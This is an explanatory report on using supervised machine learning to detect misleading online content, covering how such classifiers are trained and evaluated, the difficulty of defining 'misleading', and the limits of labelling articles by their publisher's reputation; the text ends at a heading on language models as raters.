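# Using machine learning to classify whether online content is misleading, and the limits of supervised learning

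## Misleading content and how a classifier is trained

Misinformation detection is the use of software to find false or misleading content online, usually so that a platform can label it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Much of the research uses supervised learning, in which people sort examples into misleading and not misleading, and researchers fit a statistical model to those examples. The resulting model, called a classifier, then sorts new items. In this report, content is misleading if it is likely to leave its audience with a false belief, even if none of its statements are false.

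The definition of misleading content has to go beyond falsehood because an accurate headline can mislead. In January 2021, the Chicago Tribune ran a story whose headline began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and went on to mention a CDC investigation. Each part was accurate. Gregory Michael, a 56-year-old obstetrician in Miami Beach, had his first Pfizer dose in December 2020 and died on January 3. His family described him as perfectly healthy, and the CDC, the main US public health agency, did look into the death. According to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021), the Tribune article itself noted that nobody had found a link between the shot and the death.

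The headline is misleading because it puts a healthy man's death next to his vaccination and a federal investigation, so a reader who stops there sees only one possible cause. It doesn't indicate how many such deaths would occur by chance. About 8,000 people die in the United States every day, according to WHYY's *‘Lying through truth’* (2021). In a country of some 330 million, that comes to roughly 340 deaths per million people in any two weeks. This figure is only a rough guide, since the first people vaccinated were not a cross-section of the country, but many deaths would have followed the first few million doses even if the vaccine had caused none of them.

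The suggestion that the vaccine caused the doctor's death was unsupported in January 2021 and unresolved in April. That month, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami Beach doctor died of natural causes after getting vaccine*, the county medical examiner attributed the death to complications of immune thrombocytopenia, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the blood's platelets. The examiner thought it likely that vaccination could trigger the disorder in general, but left open whether it had done so in this case. An official at the same office told AP that there was "no medical certainty" that it had. The headline is still a fair example of misleading content, but anyone who labels it has to decide whether to judge it against the evidence from January or from April.

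### False, misleading, or from an unreliable source

A few months later, a claim spread on Facebook that "An Ohio doctor died from a COVID-19 vaccine." Users had inferred it from a surgeon's obituary, which gave no cause of death, and a photograph of him holding his vaccination card. O'Rourke (2021), in *No, an Ohio doctor didn’t die from the COVID-19 vaccine*, checked the claim for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact and rated it False; the surgeon's wife said he had died of a tear in the aorta. The claim and the Tribune headline are about the same subject and leave much the same impression, but the claim includes a cause of death that a fact-checker can contradict, while the headline contains no statement that needs correcting.

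Some systems go by the source instead. In the quarter when the Tribune story was the most viewed link on Facebook in the United States, The Epoch Times had the platform's 19th most popular page, according to a New York Times report quoted in Tech.co's *Facebook Shelved a Report, Allegedly Feared It Made Them Look Bad*. The Times described The Epoch Times as a newspaper that spreads right-wing conspiracy theories. A system that scores sources would mark down everything on that page, including accurate articles, but would not flag the Tribune story. Reputation is some guide to quality, but it would have been a poor guide to coverage of this subject, because DFRLab's *Reporting inaccurately linking deaths to vaccination risks fueling vaccine hesitancy* (2021) found misleading coverage of isolated deaths in both fringe and mainstream outlets.

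Psychologists have run into the same problem. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) treat definitions based on sources and on fact-checks as complementary and imperfect. They settle on a definition based on whether a headline or claim shows signs of manipulation, and use the Tribune headline as their example. David Rand, a co-author of a study of vaccine content on Facebook, proposes a similar test in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). He suggests that headline writers consider whether a headline is likely to cause inaccurate perceptions, as well as whether it is false. Not everyone accepts definitions this broad, and much depends on who applies them.

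### What the system looks at

Whether content counts as misleading also depends on whether the system judges a claim, a headline, an article, a post, an account or a publisher. It is true that a doctor died two weeks after a vaccination, but the headline built on that claim is misleading. The article is harder to judge because its text supplied the missing caveat, though the MIT researchers think the vast majority of people who saw it on social media never clicked through. A post combines the link with whatever the person sharing it writes above it, and it can be more misleading than the article. One Facebook page shared a similar story, about a woman in Utah, with the caption "I'll pass on the vaccinations", although according to at least one of the news stories that circulated this way, her father still decided to get the shot. A system could also judge the accounts that shared the Tribune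 link, several of which regularly raise doubts about vaccines, or the publisher, an established newspaper. It could reasonably pass the Tribune story at one of these levels and flag it at another.

In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) reviewed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection and grouped them by what each method tries to classify. About 24% of the papers dealt with articles, 15% with single claims, 15% with user accounts and 20% with networks of accounts, while others scored whole websites. The scheme has no separate category for headlines, although many people read only the headline.

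### Why platforms want automation

The case for automation rests on volume and speed. Users of the most popular platforms publish hundreds of thousands of posts a minute, and small platforms have few staff to read even a modest number of posts. Human checking is also slow. PolitiFact published its verdict on the Ohio claim on May 24, 2021, nineteen days after the Facebook post. About 30% of the claim-level papers in Xiao and Mayer's review cite the slow pace of manual fact-checking as a motivation. According to the same review, online services still rely heavily on users to report posts and on human moderators to decide what to do about them.

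### Supervised learning, step by step

To score headlines, a platform first collects examples, say 10,000 headlines that its users have shared. Ideally, these are similar in subject, date and proportion of misleading headlines to the ones the system will score later.

Next, someone labels each example "misleading" or "not misleading", and the model will try to reproduce these labels. Professional fact-checkers or a crowd of ordinary readers can judge each headline. Labeling every headline by its publisher's reputation takes much less work, because nobody has to read the headlines. The model has no access to the truth except through these labels, so it also learns any systematic mistakes in them.

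The developers then keep a portion of the labelled examples, perhaps a fifth, out of training. They use this held-out set to test the classifier once it is trained.

A model works on numbers, so the developers have to convert each headline into numbers. The simplest way is to count its words and ignore their order, a representation called a bag of words. The developers can add other measurements, such as the age of the account that posted the link or how quickly other users shared it. Each word count or other measurement is called a feature.

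Fitting the model means finding the numerical relationship between features and labels. The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. The training set has five one-line film reviews, three negative and two positive, and the new review to classify is "predictable with no fun". Naive Bayes estimates the probability of drawing the new review's words at random from the negative reviews, does the same for the positive reviews, and multiplies each probability by that class's share of the training set.

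The negative reviews contain 14 words, the positive ones 9, and there are 20 different words in all. "Predictable" occurs once in the negative reviews and never in the positive ones. A zero would wipe out the whole product, so the method adds one to every count. That gives "predictable" a probability of (1+1)/(14+20), or 2/34, in the negative class and (0+1)/(9+20), or 1/29, in the positive class. "No" gets the same two values. "Fun" gets 1/34 and 2/29, and "with" drops out because it occurs in none of the five reviews. The scores are then:

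- negative: 3/5 × (2 × 2 × 1)/34³ ≈ 0.000061
- positive: 2/5 × (1 × 1 × 2)/29³ ≈ 0.000033

These become 0.65 and 0.35 when rescaled to add up to one, so the model's answer is "negative". The answer is right, but the model counts "no" as evidence for "negative" only because one of the negative reviews happened to contain the words "no surprises".

Other models do the fitting differently. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results along with a constant (Tsvetkov, 2022, *Logistic Regression*). A standard formula converts the sum into a probability, and training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Neural networks have many more weights and can take word order into account, but they also learn by fitting labelled examples. Among the article-level papers that compared several models, Xiao and Mayer found no clear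 relationship between the choice of model and performance, which suggests that the examples and labels deserve at least as much attention as the model.

The Tribune headline and the Miami Herald's April headline, which reported the medical examiner's finding, both contain the words "doctor", "died", "after", "getting" and "vaccine". A word-counting model that relies on those words will shift its scores for both headlines in the same direction. A person would notice that the Herald gave a cause of death and the Tribune left readers to infer one, but only by knowing something about vaccines and coincidence that is in neither headline.

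The fitted model gives each new item a score between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold above which the platform acts. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform would act on anything the model rates more likely misleading than not, while a threshold of 0.9 would limit action to the highest-scoring items. It is good practice to choose the threshold using a separate slice of labelled data, because tuning it on the held-out set would make the model look better than it is. After choosing the threshold, the developers run the model on the held-out examples and compare its answers with the labels.

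### Counting the errors

Imagine that the held-out set is 100 posts, 10 of them misleading, and that the classifier flags 12.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not misleading | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all posts that are misleading, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misleading, 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of misleading posts that the classifier flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-misleading posts that the classifier flags, 4 of 90, or about 4%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the 4 wrongly flagged posts, but precision divides by the 12 flagged posts and the false positive rate divides by the 90 non-misleading posts.

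Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94% in this example, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. For this reason, Google's machine-learning course advises against relying on accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

Suppose lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag 20 posts and catch 9 of the 10 misleading ones. Recall rises to 90%, but 11 of the 20 flags are wrong, so precision falls to 45% and the false positive rate rises to 12%. Which setting is better depends on whether missing a misleading post does more harm than wrongly flagging another post, which the model cannot determine. Precision also depends on the base rate. If misleading posts were much rarer than one in ten, the same recall and false positive rate would give far lower precision.

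### What a good score leaves open

About 70% of the papers in the review that report performance figures claim more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. But developers often draw the held-out examples from the same collection as the training examples, so both cover the same publishers, subjects and months. A model can then do well on the test for reasons that have little to do with whether the content is misleading.

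Xiao and Mayer tested a neural network that Nasir and colleagues had published in 2021. It had reached 99.5% accuracy on a collection of 45,000 news stories, in which every true article came from Reuters. Xiao and Mayer gathered 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from The New York Times, all of them true, and accuracy fell to 73% on the Reuters articles and 67% on the Times articles. When they altered the facts in half of the articles by swapping names, negating verbs and changing statistics, but kept the house style, the classifier was right about half the time, as it would be by guessing. The 99.5% was a real result on that collection, but a figure like that doesn't show whether a model classifies an article by its content or only recognises a familiar publisher, style or topic.

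## Deciding what the classifier should detect

Before anyone labels an example, the developers have to decide what the label means. In *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation* (2018), the information scholar Sille Obelitz Søe compared four projects for detecting misinformation on social media and found that each defined it differently. One project counted only untruths that people spread unwittingly. Another gave special weight to deliberate deception, so the two systems could label the same deliberate lie differently. Xiao and Mayer add that the tasks researchers set their detectors often differ from the problems platforms face.

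Intent is the easiest element to drop from a definition of misleading content. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Fake News!*, a review of the philosophy of misleading online content, point out that a meme does the same damage whoever made it. One person may share a claim knowing that it is false and another may share it in good faith, and a labeller can seldom tell which from the post.

### Four candidate targets

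The narrowest option is to detect false claims. A labeller then has to find the claim in a post and know whether it is true, which in the case of the Ohio surgeon meant learning how he had died. A detector for false claims would miss the Tribune headline because each part of it is accurate, yet more than 54 million people in the United States saw the story on Facebook, according to Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024). The detector would also flag errors that don't matter, since, as *Defining Misinformation* notes, a false post is not always a problem.

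Headlines that misstate their articles are easier to label, because the labeller needs only the two texts and no knowledge of vaccines. But this approach misses headlines that accurately summarize a false article. The Tribune headline is a borderline case. Every fact in it is also in the article, so a strict labeller would pass it. But it leaves out the article's caveat about the cause, and a labeller who counts that omission as a misstatement would flag it. The labelling instructions have to specify in advance whether such omissions count.

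Content that induces a false belief is the target closest to misleadingness as defined above, but it is much harder to label, because the labeller has to know the evidence on the subject and guess what readers will conclude. Labellers would probably call the Tribune headline misleading, but it matters which belief they have in mind. They couldn't say it is false that the vaccine killed this doctor, because the medical examiner left that open. The false belief would have to be more general, such as that the vaccine is a serious danger to healthy people. If two labellers don't write down the belief, they can agree on the label for incompatible reasons.

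A platform might care most about content that is likely to cause harm, in which case the labeller has to predict what readers will do. Jennifer Allen, a co-author of the Facebook vaccine study, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that reading headlines like the Tribune's lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. Her team estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have had the shot if Facebook users had not seen such articles. That estimate relies on other data to infer behaviour from intentions, so it is rougher than the finding about intentions. The bigger difficulty is that an accurate warning about a real side effect could also put people off. A labeller looking for harm would flag that warning too, unless they first checked whether it was true.

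According to *The Problem of Disinformation* (2024), scholars usually define disinformation by falsity, intent and harm together, but particular studies rarely apply all three criteria, because that would mean framing the problem in at least three separate ways. In *Misinformation Mistakes*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg complains that talk of misinformation often mixes questions of knowledge with questions of morality. If a classifier's label mixes "false" with "harmful" in this way, nobody can tell from a wrong answer which of the two the model misjudged.

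### Why the words are not enough

Content that creates false beliefs is hard to detect automatically because the same words can mislead in one situation and inform in another. The British philosopher Paul Grice described the mechanism in 1967. He observed that conversation is normally cooperative, so listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims: to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. When a speaker seems to break a maxim, listeners look for a further meaning, which Grice called an implicature, that would make the remark cooperative.

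Grice's example is a reference letter for a student applying for a philosophy job. The letter praises the student's English and regular attendance at tutorials, and says nothing else. The reader reasons that the writer taught the student and so must know more, knows that the reader wants more, and still chose to write. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy and that the writer would rather not put this on paper.

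Søe changes this story so that the student is good at philosophy and the writer wants to spoil his chances. Everything in the letter is still true, but now it misleads, and a reader could not tell it from the honest letter by the text alone.

The Tribune headline works in a similar way. A reader who expects the mention of the vaccine to be relevant will infer that the vaccine had something to do with the death. How much this implies is open to argument. One reader could conclude that "the vaccine may have killed him", which was a fair summary in January 2021, when the CDC was investigating the death. Another could conclude, falsely, that "the vaccine is dangerous for healthy people".

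Omission can mislead without any hint of this kind. Weatherall and O'Connor's example is the statement that the well-respected medical journal Lancet published an article linking autism and vaccines. It did, but it retracted the article in 2010, and hundreds of follow-up studies failed to replicate the findings. The statement will probably leave a parent who has never heard of the retraction with a false belief, but not a doctor who knows the history.

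The effect of the Tribune headline also depends on what the audience already knows. Someone who knows how many people die in any two weeks expects to see such headlines whether or not the vaccine is dangerous, and so learns little from one, but someone who assumes that healthy doctors don't die unexpectedly will think they have learned a great deal.

### The target as a function

These examples suggest that misleadingness is a function of three things: the text t, the state of the world w and the audience a. One way to write it is:

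M(t, w, a) = the share of readers in a who, after seeing t, hold a belief that is false in w and that they would not otherwise have held

The label is then "misleading" if M(t, w, a) is at least c, a cutoff that somebody has to choose. Weatherall and O'Connor's definition is a little wider, since it covers anything that tends to make an audience's beliefs less accurate, including content that only makes people less sure of something true.

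The choice of c makes a large difference. Søe cites the philosopher Don Fallis, who counts content as disinformation only if it is more likely than not to create false beliefs. Using that rule as the cutoff here would make c about one half. But that cutoff would exclude a headline even if it misled one in five of the Tribune story's 54 million viewers, or nearly 11 million people. One advantage of Fallis's rule is that a labeller can apply it to a typical reader, without knowing what every reader knows.

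A classifier that sees only the text cannot use w or a. The best it can learn is how often a given text was misleading in the training data, across all circumstances. For example, 100 posts might all consist of the Lancet sentence. Seventy are in groups for new parents, where labellers judge them misleading, and thirty are in groups for science teachers, who use the case to teach about retractions. The ideal text-only model gives every post a score of 0.7. If the platform flags them all, it is wrong about the thirty posts to teachers, and if it flags none, it is wrong about the seventy posts to parents. In general, if a text is misleading in a share q of its uses, a text-only model will misclassify at least a share min(q, 1 − q) of them. More training examples would make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but would not remove this error.

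Developers can give the model some of the missing context. The date of a post is a clue to the state of the world, and the group in which it appears is a clue to the audience. A large language model also has a good deal of knowledge from its training, though this stops at some date and may be wrong for later events. None of this helps if the labels ignore the audience, as they do when a labeller judges a headline once and developers reuse that label wherever the headline appears.

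Søe concluded that algorithms cannot work out implicatures and that automatic detection is therefore probably impossible. She based this on writings from 1992 and 2008, and it now looks outdated. A current language model will usually explain what the reference letter implies, although the letter is a textbook example that was probably in the model's training data. The rest of her argument does not depend on how well a program reads, because even a program that understood the letter perfectly could not tell whether it was honest without finding out whether the student was any good at philosophy.

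### Yee's argument that the standard itself moves

Under the formula, the text, the facts, the audience and the cutoff determine the answer. The philosopher Adrian Yee (2025), in *The limits of machine learning models of misinformation*, thinks that this leaves out the people doing the judging. He holds that judgments of misinformation depend on the informational preferences of the community that makes them. A community has conventions about what counts as good information, mostly concerning truth and misleadingness, and in his view its members judge an item to be misinformation when they perceive it as breaking those conventions. The conventions are often stable only for a while, so a model trained during one stable period may do well on test data from that period and badly on later data.

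A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model learned from and the data it meets in use. Yee sets out five kinds, but a cruder division that is standard in the field is enough to follow his argument. The texts can change, as when posts about one disease give way to posts about another. The base rate of misleading content can change, as it might in the week before an election. Or the right label for the same text can change, which is usually called concept shift. In the formula, concept shift happens when w, a or c changes and t stays the same. Yee claims that it also happens when the community changes its mind about what good information is. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) says that misinformation detectors currently lack the ability to handle distribution shifts.

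Yee considers three remedies. The first is a larger fixed training set, which he thinks inadequate. A bigger collection from 2020 would still contain only 2020 judgments. The second is to keep the public's standards from shifting by steering them towards those already in the model, which Yee rejects as unethical social engineering. He prefers the third, dynamic sampling, in which developers keep collecting fresh judgments and updating the model. But he expects even this to work less well than most people in the field suppose, because it is hard to turn a community's changing values into code. He concludes that these models are at most a kind of recommender system, like those that suggest films or products, and not literal truth detectors.

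Some claims are plainly factual, such as the claim that an Ohio doctor died from a COVID-19 vaccine. Members of a community that distrusts vaccines might reject PolitiFact's verdict and label the claim "true" in good faith, but their labels would not change what the doctor died of. Standards do matter in deciding how much evidence is enough. PolitiFact had the word of the doctor's wife, and a stricter checker might have wanted the medical records. But the two checkers would be disagreeing about how to establish the cause of death, and both could still be wrong about the cause.

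Yee's argument is therefore stronger as an account of labels than as an account of misinformation. A model trained on one community's judgments predicts what that community would say, so it is fair to call it a "recommender system". If the labellers are mostly right about matters of fact, though, the model can also be a useful guide to the facts, which a model of people's tastes cannot be. A detector of factual claims usually suffers most from changes in the world, such as a new disease or new evidence, and dynamic sampling helps with those whether or not Yee is right about communities. His argument is strongest for the parts of the false-belief target that are not factual, above all where to set the cutoff and which false beliefs are worth labelling.

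It also matters whose judgments the model copies. In an earlier paper, *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, Yee looked at where four published systems got their labels. One used a list of low-credibility sources compiled by journalists and researchers. A system that detected rumours about the 2010 earthquake in Chile used paid crowd workers, and one that detected climate denial used 30 volunteers from a website devoted to rebutting it. A system that detected doctored images on the Chinese platform Weibo relied partly on Xinhua, the state news agency.

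Yee argues that the concept of misinformation labellers use should be backed by a sound theory (construct legitimacy), and that the classifier should track that concept and give results that fit the preferences and goals of the people affected (construct validity). He wants those people to have more of a say. This seems right for choosing what the classifier should detect, but less so for individual verdicts, because people can be content with verdicts that are wrong. Most Weibo users might be content with Xinhua's rulings, for example, even if Xinhua had approved a doctored photograph.

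### Williams's dilemma

The philosopher Daniel Williams raises a more basic objection in an essay that MercatorNet's *Do conservative misinformation experts exist?* quotes. He argues that if researchers count only clear-cut falsehoods, misinformation is fairly rare, at least in Western democracies, and largely a symptom of other problems. If they add content that misleads in subtler ways, the concept becomes so broad and so dependent on values that nobody should trust misinformation experts to apply it.

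The Pulitzer Center article cites a 2020 study in which fabricated news made up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Williams adds, in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, that the people who consume a lot of misinformation are mostly already committed partisans. Experts disagree about the broader cases. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that, unlike the psychologists behind the consensus statement, he doesn't think it useful to call the Tribune story misinformation. In a 2023 survey of 150 experts, only somewhat more than half agreed or tended to agree that clickbait headlines count. Focaldata's *Misinformation in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a survey of 2,326 people in Britain, found that the word had also become politically contested, with major concerns that people don't use it in good faith.

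Critics of the narrow definition reply that the definition itself makes the problem small. An interviewee in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) says that anyone who restricts the term to claims about reptile politicians and a flat Earth will of course find that few people see or believe it. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) make the point in *Misinformed about misinformation* with two findings that seem to conflict. Researchers who counted false claims from unreliable clickbait sources found that the average user has minimal exposure, while those who counted hyperpartisan content, including content from mainstream outlets, found much larger effects. Pasquetto and colleagues recommend that researchers state which kind of content they studied and why they consider it misleading.

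Others dispute that the rare content has little effect. Nyhan himself thinks the harm is probably concentrated among the few people who consume a great deal of it. Millions saw the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, about children supposedly held captive in a Washington pizza restaurant, and one man went there with a rifle. His action would not show up in an average over millions of people. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* criticizes the usual experiments for showing people large sets of short true and false claims, which leaves out articles and videos that might persuade them more.

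These replies address the first half of the dilemma better than the second. Researchers who state their definition make their work easier to interpret, but stating a broad definition does not make it objective. Williams accepts that accurate content can mislead. He thinks the worst effects of partisan media often come from the way outlets package accurate material to support misguided narratives. According to an article from the Social Science Research Council, most researchers agree that there is a major problem but disagree about what it is. Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, go further and argue that a single theory of misinformation is neither feasible nor desirable.

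A platform needs a target that labellers can apply consistently and outsiders can check, but it doesn't need a theory of misinformation. The false-belief target can meet much of Williams's objection if the labeller has to name the belief. Whether that belief is false and whether readers form it are both questions of evidence. The platform can test the second by showing the headline to one group of people but not another, then asking both groups what they believe. The cutoff and the choice of subjects to police remain matters of values, but the platform can publish these choices, and critics can attack them without guessing at the motives behind each verdict.

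### A written target and what it leaves out

Developers often let the labels they can get determine what a classifier detects. In *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023), two social scientists and two data scientists at the University of Bristol studied how this happens. They met regularly for about eight months to discuss each decision while the data scientists built a detector. The project's dataset held roughly 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations, and 95% were labelled "misinformation", leaving only about 650 to show the model what acceptable content looks like. A model trained on such a dataset can learn a lot about what fact-checkers choose to rebut without learning what misleads people. The team does not claim that its findings from this one project apply everywhere,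 but any developer who starts from fact-checkers' verdicts should expect a similar imbalance.

Written instructions for labellers at least bring such choices into the open. For headlines, they might read:

> Judge the headline together with the picture and caption that appear with it. Label it misleading if together they would cause at least one in five adults with no special knowledge of the subject to believe a specific claim that evidence available on the posting date shows to be false. Write down the claim and the evidence against it. If you cannot name the claim, do not use the label.

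The one-in-five figure and the general adult audience are both choices, and a platform for doctors would choose differently. Labellers will have to estimate the share for most items, but the developers can survey readers on a sample to check the estimates. Under these instructions the Tribune headline is probably misleading. The labeller would write down something like "this vaccine is a serious danger to healthy people", and cite the clinical trials, which showed no sign of such a danger. Allen's team reported a fall in readers' intentions to get vaccinated, which suggests that readers formed some such belief but doesn't show how many did, so the label is uncertain.

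The classifier should not flag satire that readers recognise as satire. Whether they recognise it depends on how the item appears, so the author's intention is not enough to exempt it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* reports that in February 2025 Google's AI-generated search summaries presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The classifier should flag the summary but not the original story, because the summary lost the cues that marked the story as a joke.

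Opinion is also outside the classifier's scope, because no evidence can show that "vaccine mandates are wrong" is false. But the rest of a post that contains an opinion is still in scope. One Facebook page captioned a story about a woman's death "I'll pass on the vaccinations". The caption states a personal choice, but the post as a whole can leave readers believing something false about why she died.

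A classifier that judges items individually will also miss campaigns built from accurate ones. Kate Starbird, who studies election rumours at the University of Washington, argues that disinformation is a strategy and not a piece of content, since campaigns often work by selectively amplifying stories that may all be true. A labeller who sees one story at a time cannot see this selection.

Claims about unsettled science are the hardest to exclude from what the classifier detects. A US National Academies committee at first defined misinformation about science as information that counters the scientific consensus. Its chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, acknowledged that this raises the questions of when a consensus exists and when dissent is legitimate. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a Wuhan laboratory as a conspiracy theory, but fact-checkers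 and the media changed their position in early 2021 as calls grew to take it seriously. Around that time, Facebook's automatic system labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and Facebook corrected the label after the outlet that published it complained of censorship.

Labellers can avoid some of these mistakes by using a separate category, "not settled", for claims that the evidence neither supports nor rules out. The developers should keep these items out of the training data, because labelling them "not misleading" would train the model to treat them as acceptable. The classifier should still detect posts that claim certainty where there is none, such as "scientists have proved that the virus came from a lab", because they make a false statement about the evidence. Excluding unsettled claims limits the classifier most at the start of an epidemic,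 when almost everything about the disease is unsettled and platforms most want help.

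## Labelling articles by the reputation of their publisher

To label headlines against written instructions, somebody has to read each one and look up the evidence. Developers can avoid that work by using a list of news sites that some organisation has rated. They match each article's web address to the list and give the article its publisher's rating. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled the 4.2 million articles in their misinfo-general benchmark this way from the ratings of 488 publishers, an average of about 8,600 articles per rating. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) uses the same method to train a quality classifier, but acknowledges that article-level labels would be preferable and are hard to produce for tens of thousands of articles.

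This method assumes that standards of journalism differ systematically between publishers, so better publishers generally produce better articles (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023, *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*). This seems broadly right, but every article from a publisher gets the same label, so how useful the labels are depends on how often an article is better or worse than its publisher's reputation suggests.

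### How the ratings are made

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, has journalists and editors judge each site on nine criteria. A site either gets all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, gives these weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
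| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its authors | 5 |

The first criterion is fairly close to this report's definition of misleadingness, since it covers facts presented in a way that would give an average reader a significantly distorted view. But it applies to the site as a whole and is worth only 22 of the 100 points. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. A site that fails the first criterion will probably fail the second too, because NewsGuard lists failing the first as one of the reasons for failing the second. If it passed the other seven, it would score exactly 60 and count as "Credible with Exceptions". A site that published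 nothing false, but never issued corrections, mixed news with opinion and failed all four disclosure criteria (the last four in the table), would score 50 and count as unreliable. Real sites will seldom fit either pattern exactly, since outlets that publish falsehoods tend not to correct them. Still, a score near 60 is weak evidence of whether any particular article misleads.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a smaller operation, but researchers use its ratings heavily because they are easy to obtain. According to MBFC's *About This Data*, 40% of its score for factual reporting depends on uncorrected errors that credible third parties have flagged, 25% on sourcing and 25% on transparency. An outlet that no fact-checker examines can't fail a fact check, so the largest component is probably least informative about obscure sites. MBFC's *Methodology*, which covers sources reviewed since January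 2025, describes the ratings as "structured human assessments".

NewsGuard's ratings also depend on human judgment. It consults publishers before failing them on a criterion, and Nieman Lab reported that it reversed its judgment of the website of the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, after a senior executive there objected. NewsGuard accepted that a few arguably deceptive headlines had to be weighed against the number of stories on the site, and said that it had made a mistake. This is a sensible way to judge a publisher, but a developer who copies the rating onto articles gives the deceptive headlines the same label as everything else.

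### How far the lists agree

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and MBFC. The correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The team interprets this as substantial agreement about the sites' relative quality.

The team then merged the ratings into one score. Most sites were missing from most lists, so they first estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measurements that captures as much of their variation as possible. The combination it found captured 68% of the variation. The resulting scores, which run from 0 to 1 and cover 11,520 websites, have become a standard tool. The published scores exclude NewsGuard's ratings because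 the company does not allow their inclusion. Reuters scores 1.00, The New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05. The Chicago Tribune scores 0.87, so a dataset built on these scores would count the "healthy doctor" headline as reliable.

Turning a ranking into labels for a classifier requires a cutoff, and rating lists agree less on the labels than on the ranking. Many researchers have borrowed NewsGuard's cutoff of 60 and applied it to other scales. Lin and colleagues show that 80% of the sites on a list rated by professional fact-checkers fall below 0.60, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, another rating organisation. Part of the gap exists because the two lists cover different sites. But the Tribune is on both, with 0.58 from the fact-checkers and 0.90 from Ad Fontes, so the same cutoff labels it unreliable on one list and reliable on the other.

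Even studies that use the same merged score use different cutoffs. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) divides high from low quality at 0.5, while *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) sets the cutoff for high trustworthiness at 0.6. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), a study of links on Telegram, has three classes, with cutoffs at 0.33 and 0.66. Fox News would be high quality in the first study, below the high-trustworthiness cutoff in the second and "questionable" in the third.

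An earlier comparison found much less agreement between lists. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) examines five lists of fake news sites that more than 20 studies had relied on. Only 5.7% of the sites were on all five, and close to half were on just one. Bozarth and colleagues applied each list to the same collection of tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from the 2016 US election, and calculated the share of news links that led to fake news sites. Depending on the list, the share ranged from about 2% to about 40%. Most of the difference came from sites with "mixed" factual records, which some lists include and others leave out. These sites were shared four to five times as often as the average site on their list. Without them, the share still varied fifteenfold, from 1.3% to 20.1%.

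The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues measured whether raters who score the same site give it similar scores, and Bozarth and colleagues measured whether list-makers include the same sites. A site can be absent from a list of bad sites because someone examined it and found it acceptable, or because nobody examined it. One of Lin's six sources, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites, so the team had to give every site it omits the top score of 1. One of those sites was whatdoesitmean.com, which scores 0.11 or lower on the other lists that include it. A developer who treats every unlisted publisher as reliable will make this error many times.

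Coverage is also uneven between countries. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found merged scores for only 40.9% of the British and American outlets in its search results, though those outlets accounted for 71.6% of the results. It dropped Brazil from the analysis because most Brazilian outlets had no score. NewsGuard says it covers more than 35,000 sources and over 95% of engagement, which would leave fewer gaps among popular sites, but its ratings are not free.

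### Language models as raters

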